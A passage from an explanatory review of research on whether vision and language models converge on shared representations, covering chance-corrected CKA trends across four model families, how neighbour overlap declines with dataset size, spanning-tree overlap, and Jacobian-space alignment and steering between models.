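*From Plato to Aristotle*, from October 2026, also finds that the neighbour trend survives the correction, but argues that the correction can remove the CKA trend when it is applied to the best score over many pairs of layers. Suppose, for example, that the best CKA between two models is 0.30, in a pair of layers where chance alone would give 0.05. Another pair has many more effective dimensions, and chance gives 0.25 there. The threshold for the best score is then about 0.25, so the corrected score is only about 0.07, although the match is far above chance in the layers where it occurs. If the chance level of the widest layers grows faster with model size than the best score does, the correction can remove or reverse a real trend.

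The test covered four families of language models. The trend is the rank correlation between CKA and language model size.

| Language models | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the researchers chose the layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the corrected CKA trend kept its sign in all four families. The trend also persisted with a version of CKA whose expected value is zero for unrelated networks. The researchers conclude that it is still an open question whether models converge on global structure, meaning the distances between all inputs.

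They do not claim to have shown that it happens, and some of their results make any trend hard to trust. For BLOOMZ, they measured a CKA trend of 0.70 and a neighbour-overlap trend of 0.84 at the middle layer, after capping extreme activations as Huh and colleagues had done. Without capping, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. So even the trend in the measure that survived the correction by Gröger and colleagues can reverse depending on how the activations are prepared. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families each have only three sizes, and three numbers fall in perfectly increasing order by chance one time in six.

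#### How local is the agreement?

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that, with a fixed number of neighbours, the overlap between vision and language models collapsed as the comparison grew to up to a million image–caption pairs. The overlap persisted only if the number of neighbours grew with the number of pairs, and the paper concluded that the two kinds of model share only a coarse structure.

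*From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of the collapse to a change of scale. Among 256 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a dog may include any other animal, while among 16,384 they may all be dogs of the same breed. The larger set therefore tests a finer kind of agreement. The paper measures this agreement for different kinds of model pairs as the number of images increases from 256 to 16,384. The last column below is calculated from the median rates of decline it reports.

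| Pair of models | Pairs tested | Neighbour overlap left after the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Two seeds of Pythia-410M | 4 | About 96% |
| Two vision models | 10 | About 42% |
| A vision model and a language model | 15 | About 9% |
| Unrelated models (expected by chance) | – | About 2% |

Two runs of one training recipe agree on fine distinctions almost as well as on coarse ones, while a vision model and a language model agree mainly on the coarse ones. The overlap between the vision and language models on the largest set was only 0.0085, though that is about 14 times what chance would give. The missing detail may be due to the captions rather than the models, since a short caption rarely contains enough information to tell two similar photographs apart.

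*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) offers a third measure, the overlap between two models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects all the inputs using links with the smallest possible total length. Because the tree includes every input, the paper interprets overlap as shared global structure. But the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared, so the measure mostly reflects agreement about nearest neighbours. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance predicts, but the number did not clearly increase with model size.

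### Newer models and a test of behaviour

Some researchers have questioned whether the trend continues in newer language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, find that it does if the captions are clean and informative enough, which supports the view that poor captions can hide agreement between models. They also find that vision and language models remain much less alike than two models of the same kind. If networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, they are still some way from it.

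Networks with similar representations can still use them differently. Usama and Chang think language models represent their inputs similarly but diverge when reasoning, much as mammals share early stages of vision but differ in how they plan and move. Their evidence relies on CKA, which was higher for untrained models than for trained ones, so it is weak support for both the similarity and the divergence.

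*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes a more direct comparison of language and vision models. For each word, the researchers calculated the direction in a language model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They did the same for each category in image classifiers. They then used some of the words to fit a rotation between a language model and a vision model, and found that it roughly aligned the two models' directions.

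The researchers also took a word's direction from a model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to the activations of a second model that reads both images and text. The second model named a different object in the picture, but only in the part of the image where they had added the direction. This resembles the steering experiment between English and German models, but the two models here differ more, though less than a text-only model and an image-only model would, because the second model had also learned from text and had to answer in words.
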